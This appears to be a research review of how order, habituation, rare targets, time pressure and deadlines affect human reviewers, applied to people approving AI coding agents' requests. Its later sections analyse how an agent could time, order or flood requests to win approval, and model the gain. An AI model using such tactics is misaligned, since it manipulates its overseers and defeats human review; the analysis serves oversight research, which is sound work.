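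The participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they probably gave the last file less attention. When the researchers revealed the defects and asked whether a file's position had affected their chances of finding them, about three-quarters of the participants said no.

A much larger follow-up found a far weaker pattern in real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 proposed changes and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. This was the case for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The overall difference in position between files with and without a later fix was tiny (d = 0.044).

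This does not contradict the experiment, because a later bug fix is only a crude sign that a reviewer missed something. The researchers identified fixes from words such as "error" in the programmers' notes, and by that standard more than half of all files had a bug. A fix may also have been for a bug introduced after the review. Alphabetical order isn't random either, since a file's name often reflects what it does. In addition, only very large changes have a thirtieth file. Rahman and colleagues present their result as an association. They also found that each extra file in a change was associated with 8.7% lower odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file.

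### How order compares with weather

Averaged over all cases, the effects of order range from half a percentage point for asylum judges to 8 points for loan officers on flat pay and about 17 for the code reviewers. The effects are larger when the case is close or the reviewer has little incentive to be accurate. The average effect for asylum judges is no bigger than some of the temperature estimates from the same courts. Order effects are better supported than weather effects because the evidence is of higher quality, not because the effects are larger.

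Researchers randomised the order of cases in the loan and code-review experiments, which no study of heat in the courts could do with temperature. Several of the order studies also had a record of the right answer, such as where the pitch went, whether the borrower repaid or which file contained the defect, so researchers could identify mistakes as well as changes in leniency. Compensation was strongest on ambiguous pitches and after streaks, as the theory predicts. By contrast, the effect of heat on asylum decisions was not upheld by Spamann's re-analysis. Order can also affect decisions more directly than outdoor heat can, since reviewers know what they have just read and decided.

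None of these order studies was a registered report, and they found effects in different directions. Approving one case made asylum judges less likely to approve the next, while a harsh inspection made food inspectors harsher at the next one. If a reviewer of AI agents has just refused a bad request, compensation and contrast would both help the next request, but a reviewer who reacted like the inspectors would search it more thoroughly. Position effects are more consistent, since later work got less attention or lower marks in each setting. They don't always favour the person being judged, because students graded later lost marks, while later defects were missed.

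## Habituation and rare problems in long review sessions

In the code-review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers gave the last of five files less attention than the first. Someone who supervises a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, nearly all of them harmless, and even a rested reviewer who has just started can approve a harmful one.

One reason reviewers miss problems in long sessions is habituation, in which a response such as careful reading weakens after many similar, harmless prompts. The reviewer recognises a familiar kind of prompt and clicks "approve" without taking in the words. Another reason is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of the things being looked for, such as tumours, knives in suitcases or dangerous commands, when they are rare. This effect can occur in a reviewer who reads every word but has stopped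 expecting to find anything.

Rest should help a tired reviewer, but not one who has habituated to the prompts or stopped expecting trouble. A habituated reviewer might start reading again if the prompts looked different, while one who has stopped expecting trouble might need to see more bad requests. The three problems are hard to tell apart in a long session because each prompt makes the reviewer a little more tired, repeats a familiar screen and adds to the evidence that bad requests are rare.

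Where reviewers routinely approve what they see, habituation and the prevalence effect typically lead them to approve something bad. The direction of these effects is therefore fairly predictable, unlike that of heat or tiredness.

### Why people miss rare targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a classic laboratory experiment in which people looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss at least 40% of targets when 10% or fewer of the displays contain one.

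The usual explanation is that people change their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they report a target. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should refuse a request when:

(chance of this evidence if the request is bad ÷ chance of it if harmless) > (harmless requests ÷ bad requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

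If half of all requests are bad and both mistakes do equal harm, the right-hand side is 1, and the reviewer should refuse anything that looks more like a bad request than a harmless one. If only one request in a hundred is bad and the harms are still equal, the right-hand side is 99, and the reviewer should refuse only blatant cases. If, at that same rate, a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the threshold should return to 1.

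A stricter criterion reduces both false alarms and correct detections, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that pattern in early studies. But people also search less when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies found that they look at fewer objects, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many misses to people giving up too soon. Some misses may also be motor errors, in which people get used to pressing the "nothing here" key and press it too early. The same error in a reviewer clicking "approve" would look much like habituation.

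These misses happen while the target is still on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance studies used signals that appeared briefly, whereas a medical image stays up until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays up until the reviewer moves on.

The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter too. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-search game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who often catches an agent deleting the wrong file may therefore still be poor at noticing a kind of mistake the agent has hardly ever made.

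### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Professionals are also affected. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that period ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases together in a laboratory, so half of the mammograms they saw there showed cancer.

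The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the difference, since the radiologists did better in the laboratory, where they read 100 mammograms in one sitting of about three hours.

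The setting changed along with the prevalence, however. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but radiologists in the laboratory may also have looked harder because they knew researchers were checking their answers. Varying only the prevalence would be difficult. Radiologists would become suspicious if half the patients in a clinic had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy mammograms.

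A change of criterion probably explains only part of the gap. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the radiologists had told cancer from healthy tissue equally well in both places and had only become more reluctant to report cancer, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17% under the standard model, well short of 30%. A less thorough search might explain the rest, though 100 cases are too few to be sure.

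When problems are rare, a reviewer can miss a larger share of them and still miss fewer in total. Among 1,000 patients, missing 12% of cancers at 50% prevalence leaves 60 undetected, while missing 30% at 1% prevalence leaves three. Similarly, an agent that rarely makes bad requests may be safer overall even though its reviewer catches a smaller share of them. The smaller total is not very reassuring if a single wrong approval can do great harm.

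More recent work suggests much of the effect may come from boredom. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, prevalence often added little to its predictions.

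The title claims more than the conclusion, which is that rarity probably has some direct effect as well. The experiment also varied prevalence but not mind wandering, so it can't establish how many misses mind wandering caused. If the mind-wandering account is right, though, reviewers miss bad requests less because they have judged them unlikely than because they aren't thinking about the request at all, which makes the prevalence effect more like habituation.

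### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The most direct evidence on AI oversight comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on a coding study in a purpose-built environment, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

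The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had blocked. The other two figures in this table can be calculated from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

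The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could have moved the overall figure by only about 2 percentage points either way. But the decline during sessions explains little of the failure. If the testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and some 874 would still have got through. They were already letting most of these commands through early on, before the session could have done much to wear down their attention. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, or they may never have treated the prompts as something to read.

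### Did the testers change?

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the command appeared after a fixed amount of time, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then than testers who read each one. Comparing early and late commands would then partly mean comparing careful testers with careless ones.

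The whole decline could come from a difference between the people who met the command early and those who met it late. Suppose careful testers block 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones block 4%, no matter when they meet them. If four-fifths of the people who met the command early were careful, the early rate would be about 17%. If only one in sixteen of those who met it late was careful, the late rate would be 5%, even though nobody had become less attentive. The real groups may have differed less, and some of the decline may well reflect a real loss of attention, but the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

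Random placement would show whether the number of earlier prompts matters, but not why, because testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts were more tired, more used to the screen and more confident that nothing bad was coming.

A more serious objection to the 13.6% itself is that the testers weren't protecting their own code. A tester might have noticed that a command could wipe the project and approved it anyway, because the project existed only for the study. Developers reviewing their own work might do much better. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

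High stakes don't guarantee careful review, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, including 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven kinds of agent action, these 65 reported approving without close review more often than the other developers did. The survey can't show why, but its results make it harder to attribute Anthropic's result entirely to testers having nothing at stake.

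Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, their 5% refusal rate for harmful commands late in the session would be barely better than refusing at random.

Finally, Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default in its product. It had an interest in showing a large gap between people and software, and it has not published the commands or the full data. The testers' own score may be less distorted than the comparison with the check, which may favor the software. In its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which its agent had overstepped. It conceded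 that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who manually approves every action with care, though it is unclear how many people do.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic infers from this that many users click through the prompts reflexively.

The 97% figure is weak evidence for that. A good reviewer would approve most requests from a mostly well-behaved agent. If 10 requests in 1,000 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. But a reviewer who refuses 30 requests in 1,000 at random also reaches 97%, so distinguishing good reviewing from random refusal requires knowing which requests were bad.

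People reject plans and commands for different reasons, which weakens the comparison with plans that seems to suggest the same users will say no when they are paying attention. A user might reject a safe plan just to ask for a revision, because it puts a button in the wrong place or uses an unfamiliar library. A command that lists the files in a folder gives the user little to disagree with. Plans also arrive less often and explain more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on one line, which gives the reviewer the least information.

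Anthropic's figures therefore compare different requests, so the gap between 3% and 39% can't measure the effect of habituation.

The settings users choose are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of those users may have been working in a sealed-off environment where mistakes could do little damage. Still, many people evidently don't think the prompts are worth reading.

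### Habit, or prompts that say too little?

Developers' own accounts offer some support for habituation. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Just under half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". These are self-reports, and people who have stopped noticing prompts may not know it.

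Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Many people seem to read code closely but approve commands with little scrutiny. This suggests that tiredness or a careless temperament isn't the main cause, since either would probably affect both tasks. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't, so knowing about the risks didn't go with greater caution. That gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier users may still differ in ways the survey missed.

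Another reason to read code but skip commands is that a command may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains, which even an attentive reviewer can't judge from the prompt.

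Uninformative prompts and habituation probably reinforce each other. If people rarely learn anything from reading prompts carefully, they have a good reason to stop, and may then skip the occasional informative one. The distinction between the two matters for estimating how much an agent could gain from a long run of harmless requests, because those requests made no difference if the reviewer couldn't have understood the dangerous one anyway.

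### When bad requests are common

In an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the seven on average, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

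The prevalence effect predicts a difference in this direction, since 39% of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. The short session can't be the main reason, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands early on. But Yan's participants also read descriptions in plain language, about familiar things like money and privacy. Some of the actions were hardly dangerous, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant do. Because of these other differences, comparing the two studies can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity.

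Rarity and repetition alone don't easily explain another result in the same experiment. A second group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. Most chose "ask". They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, and about half of those prompts concerned actions that went too far. They approved 66.8% of these out-of-bounds actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything, even though seeing fewer prompts, with out-of-bounds actions more common among them, should have helped them catch more.

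Selection explains part of this, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it. But even with the automatic decisions included, 60% of the out-of-bounds actions in the second group went ahead. Yan also added some members of that group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. If the result is real, perhaps people who had set rules felt the system was already protecting them.

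In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Two-thirds of the tasks involved faulty code, so people can miss most hidden problems even when problems are common.

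The study also offers weak evidence that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was barely significant, and those 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants also fixed 39% of hidden defects that came before the visible failure. There is no obvious reason why a failure followed by a success should leave people far less alert than they were at the start, so chance or differences between the tasks probably exaggerated the drop.

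Participants improved over the whole session, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them how their earlier solutions did. Practice may also have contributed. Reviewing doesn't inevitably get worse in a longer session, at least when people find out what they missed. Reviewers of permission prompts usually don't find out, because an approval that causes no visible damage looks the same as a correct one.

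Good outcomes don't prove that overseers were paying attention, either. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent that operated websites containing manipulative designs, such as misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervision made them less likely to fall for the designs. But their attention narrowed, and they avoided some designs without noticing them.

### Suspicion of AI-written code

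Reviewers might make up for all this by being warier of work they know to be an AI's, and many say they are. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If doubt remained after the review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block a human-written one.

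Experiments give less reason to rely on that caution. The same paper describes a study by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labelling a revision as AI or human work had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers who say they are suspicious of an agent may therefore review its work much as they would a human colleague's, and miss more of its errors if the work is hard to follow.

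Records from real projects give mixed evidence about how carefully people review AI-generated code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect greater care or more faults to discuss. They also cite a study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

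## Deadlines and the choice of moment

When an AI agent submits a software change at ten to six on a Friday, the timing could affect the reviewer's decision in several ways. The reviewer may have only ten minutes for a review that needs forty. A weekly target or other close deadline may give the reviewer a reason to clear the queue. Or the agent may have held the change back since the morning because its changes tend to be approved on Friday evenings.

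Time pressure is only partly an incidental condition, because a reviewer with ten minutes also reads less of the change than one with forty.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office spends an average of 19 hours on an application. That covers reading it, searching for similar earlier inventions (the "prior art"), writing any rejection and answering the applicant's arguments. The Office sets the hours according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15%.

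Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random among the eight to fifteen examiners in a technology group, so an examiner's applications should be about as good after a promotion as before it. The table gives the hours for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the same examiner's grant rate across all fields.

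| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Change in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

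When the hours fell by about half, the grant rate, which averaged 68% overall, rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. By comparison, the study of Swedish nurses was consistent with a shift of at most 4 or 5 points after six hours of work.

The legal default explains why the shortage of time favoured patent applicants. An examiner who can't give grounds for refusing a patent has to grant it, and granting requires almost no written justification. On the Israeli parole boards, refusing was quicker, so the same shortage of time might have pushed those judges towards refusal. Someone reviewing an AI agent's requests is probably more like the patent examiner, since approving takes one click and refusing may mean working out what is wrong.

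The examiners cut back most on the work that took longest. To reject an invention as obvious, they usually have to combine several earlier documents, whereas a single document can show that an invention isn't new. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of their rejections that rested on obviousness fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average share of 45% across the sample. They also supplied a smaller share of the prior art listed in the patents they granted, a crude sign that they searched less.

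The extra patents seem to have been weak ones. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. Suppose, using round numbers close to these estimates, that examiners with plenty of time grant 610 of 1,000 applications, and both foreign offices accept half of those, or 305. Examiners with less time grant 710, of which both foreign offices accept 43%, again about 305. On these figures, none of the hundred extra patents would have succeeded abroad. The real number is surely higher, because the 7-point estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points and most patents have no foreign counterpart to check. But the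 result is hard to explain as busy examiners simply being less fussy about good applications.

Most of the rise in the grant rate came before examiners could sign decisions alone, a freedom that might also lead them to grant more because nobody is checking. They gain that right for some decisions late in GS-13 and for all of them at GS-14. An examiner who had just reached GS-13 still needed a senior colleague's signature, and by then the grant rate had risen by 14.8 of the eventual 18.6 points, or 6.6 of 10.3 after adjusting for experience.

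Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may have relaxed informally before that, but they point out that grant rates jumped at each promotion and then drifted down while the examiner stayed at the same grade. At GS-14, the rate fell by more than 5 percentage points by the ninth year. Examiners learning to work within a tighter time allowance would produce that pattern. Lighter supervision would produce it only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then slowly became stricter again.

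Giving every examiner the GS-7 time allowance would lower the Patent Office's grant rate by an estimated 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. The data can't distinguish examiners who read less from those who judged the same material less well, so the full effect can't be attributed to an incidental condition.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

A deadline adds a penalty for finishing late. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted time limits on its reviews. The limit was six months for drugs that promised a significant advance and twelve months for others, with the longer limit cut to ten months after 1997. The agency had to meet the limit for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once it had missed the deadline for a drug, it had less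 reason to hurry.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, disagreed. "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," she told reporters, according to CTV News, adding that the agency could always refuse a drug whose safety was in question.

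The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them and published corrected figures, but maintained that the agency's own records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected version, which Fierce Healthcare summarises, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, or about 13 drugs against 11. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but with numbers this small, a few misclassified drugs could change the result considerably.

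Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data and first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of the agency's decisions. Among high-priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth month and twelve times the rate in the eighth. Drugs submitted before 1992 showed no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which is very hard to explain without the deadline.

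The evidence on safety is less precise. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. Their odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the data support an increase but leave its size very uncertain.

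Doubtful drugs may take longer to review and so be approved close to the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience, and they repeated the analysis on closely matched drugs. They accept that an observational study can't remove every such difference. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably no easier to assess, and this is some evidence against the explanation.

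The re-analysis is not independent, because Carpenter led both studies. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites two papers that cast doubt on how robust the 2008 result is, a 2008 letter and a 2017 analysis with two authors in common.

If the effect is real, the most likely cause is a rushed final stage. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they had too little time to debate applications and rushed to finish drug labels at the end. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency was less likely to consult its outside advisers about drugs under the deadline system. Like the patent examiners, the reviewers seem to have decided on less evidence.

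### Clearing the desk in December

Regulators also rush when no rule requires it. Cohen and colleagues collected approval dates from the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, and found that 18.6% of approvals came in December, compared with an average of 7.4% for the other months. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, so an official target is an unlikely reason for its December peak. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials like to finish pending work before the new year.

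Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. By the usual standard, the European estimate is clearly statistically significant, but the American one falls just short. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but the American result held up after the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug. They also estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but that figure is much less certain because they assumed that the drugs caused every extra death in the reports.

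Drug companies have much to gain from a lenient review, so Cohen and colleagues checked whether they timed their applications to fall due in December. That would mean applying in February for an ordinary drug and in June for a priority drug. American application dates showed no sign of this, and drugs due in December were no more harmful than others. Companies may not have known about the pattern. Even if they had, waiting several months for a lenient reviewer would have lost them months of sales, with no guarantee that the agency would decide on time.

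Both drug studies analysed only drugs that eventually won approval, so they could detect earlier or more careless approvals, but not whether deadlines make regulators approve more drugs overall. A drug approved on 28 December might have won approval in January anyway, perhaps with a better label. Of the three studies, only the patent study also measured refusals.

### Bad news on a Friday

Company managers can usually choose the day they announce results, and they have long had a reputation for leaving bad news until Friday. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, tested whether investors pay less attention then. They analysed 143,583 quarterly announcements from 1995 to 2006 and measured how far each company's earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. Share prices initially responded 15% less to surprises announced on Fridays than to those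 on other days, but the delayed response over the following weeks was 70% larger. Trading volume around Friday announcements was 8% lower.

In their model, some investors are distracted and miss the news, so the price moves too little at first and catches up when they notice. A manager who cares about next year's price gains nothing by choosing Friday, but one who cares about tomorrow's price should announce bad news when more investors are distracted. Managers behaved as though they believed this. An earlier version of the paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, reported that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to fall short of forecasts.

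Even on these figures, the gain from announcing on a Friday is small and temporary. On other weekdays, about 40% of the total response was delayed. Suppose a disappointing result announced on a Tuesday takes $6 off the share price at once and $4 more over the following weeks. Applying the Friday percentages, the price would fall by $5.10 at once and $6.80 later. The manager would put off 90 cents of the fall, but shareholders would end up worse off because the total fall would be $11.90 instead of $10.

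The model doesn't predict that larger total, since the day of the announcement should make no difference once everyone has caught up. The larger total may be noise, or companies that announce on Fridays may differ from the rest. There is good reason to suspect that they differ. Only 5.7% of the announcements came on a Friday, and about four-fifths of the whole sample came from companies that rarely or never used that day, so comparing Fridays with other days largely means comparing different companies. DellaVigna and Pollet found similar results after adjusting for company size and other characteristics, but acknowledged that they could not control for every difference.

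Later research attributes much of the pattern to the companies that make Friday announcements. The weak response appeared only after announcements made on Friday evening, when the market had closed, and the companies that made them also drew a weaker response to their news on other weekdays. If investors neglect these companies all week, moving bad news to Friday does very little to hide it.

Managers' habit of releasing bad results late in the week isn't proof that the timing helps them, because people can keep using a tactic that doesn't work. Bad results may also come out then for more ordinary reasons, such as a company in trouble taking longer to agree its accounts.

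### When an agent decides when to ask

If investors are distracted on a Friday, later trading can correct the share price, but a reviewer's approval may be final. If a reviewer lets an agent delete a database on Friday evening, being more attentive on Monday won't bring it back. A brief lapse in attention that gains a company almost nothing could therefore be much more useful to an agent whose request takes effect at once.

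An agent also has finer control over timing than a drug company does. A company that applies in February can only hope for a decision in December, while an agent that submits at 5:40 may know to within a few minutes when its reviewer will look. How useful this control is depends on the type of deadline. If an organisation promises to answer every request within an hour, the hour is counted from when the request arrives, as the review period is at the FDA, so submitting at a different time brings the request no closer to its deadline. A Friday release or a monthly target is the same for every request in the queue, so an agent could submit just before it.

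The agent could also reduce the time available for each request. A reviewer who gets twelve changes at five o'clock and leaves at six has five minutes for each, along with the cognitive load of having twelve open at once. The end of the day can work as a deadline too, as it did for the food inspectors who cited fewer violations when a visit threatened to make them late. But the patent estimates can't be scaled down to minutes, because they come from people who had too few hours for the work. A reviewer who needs two minutes for a routine change still has enough time when the time available falls from ten minutes to five. The risk is in approving changes whose faults show up only when someone compares several files, just as an examiner has to compare several documents to see that an invention is obvious.

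The effect of timing also depends heavily on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A patent examiner who runs out of time without finding grounds for refusal has to grant the patent. The FDA can miss its deadline, though doing so has consequences. A programmer can often leave a request that arrives late on Friday until Monday, in which case the agent has waited a weekend for no benefit. An agent gains most from choosing its moment when unanswered requests go ahead automatically, or when waiting would do so much harm that the reviewer feels obliged to decide that evening.

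## How much control over conditions can add

In nearly all the studies so far, the condition varied by chance or because an experimenter shuffled it, so the averages mix moments that favour approval with moments that don't. An agent that controlled a condition could use only the favourable moments, and it could set several conditions at once.

The table lists the main effects. The last column assumes an agent that submits and orders its own requests.

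| Condition | Size of the effect | Strength of the evidence | Could an AI agent plausibly control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in a parole session | Favourable rulings fell from 65% to nearly zero in the 2011 study, and from about 60% to 30% in newer files | Moderate for some effect; weak for the original size, much of which Glöckner reproduced with a judge who makes no errors | Yes, if it orders the queue |
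| Tiredness over a shift | Nurses' urgency ratings rose by d = 0.05, with an upper limit of about 0.10 | Strong evidence against a large effect, from Andersson and colleagues | Partly, by choosing when to submit |
| Workload at the moment of decision | Doctors ordered 4% more tests per standard deviation of load | Moderate, from one hospital | Yes, through the number of open requests |
| Outdoor temperature | 1.07 points fewer asylum grants per 10°F as published; 0.27 points more in Spamann's larger sample | The original claim failed re-analysis, and Roodman agrees | No, though it might control the room's temperature |
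| Fine particles indoors | 2.1 points more chess errors per 10 micrograms | Moderate | Only with access to the ventilation |
| The previous decision | 0.5 points for asylum judges, 8 for loan officers on flat pay | Good, but food inspectors reacted in the opposite direction | Partly, by ordering its requests |
| Last place in a code review | 17 points fewer defects found | One randomised experiment with 106 people | Yes |
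| Many harmless prompts | Testers blocked 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later, according to Anthropic | Large sample, but the command's position may not have been random | Yes |
| Rare problems | Radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic and 12% in a laboratory | Good in laboratories; the clinic also differed in other ways | Yes, through its mix of requests |
| Less time per case | Patent grants rose by 10 to 19 points when hours halved | Good, but examiners also searched less | Partly, by submitting late or in bulk |
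| Friday announcements | Share prices responded 15% less at first | Weak | Yes |

These effect sizes can't be added together, because they are in different units and come from different mixes of close and clear cases. Even so, the conditions an agent could most easily control, such as order and the number of prompts, tend to have larger effects than heat or tiredness and often affect how much of the work a reviewer takes in.

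### A reviewer with a threshold

A simple model puts these effects on one scale. A reviewer approves a request when:

merit + occasion noise > threshold

Merit here means how good the request seems to this reviewer, averaged over all the occasions when they might see it. Occasion noise follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose one condition, perhaps the time of day, explains 1% of the variance in that noise. Its correlation with the noise is then 0.1, the square root of 0.01, so moving the condition by one standard deviation moves the reviewer's impression by 0.1. An agent that sets the condition two standard deviations from its mean, in the helpful direction, raises the impression by 0.2.

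Take a request that the reviewer approves 5% of the time. Its merit must be 1.645 below the threshold, because the noise exceeds 1.645 on 5% of occasions. After a lift of 0.2, it needs noise of only 1.445, which happens on 7.4% of occasions. (Holding the condition fixed also removes its own 1% of the noise, which would make the figure 7.3%.)

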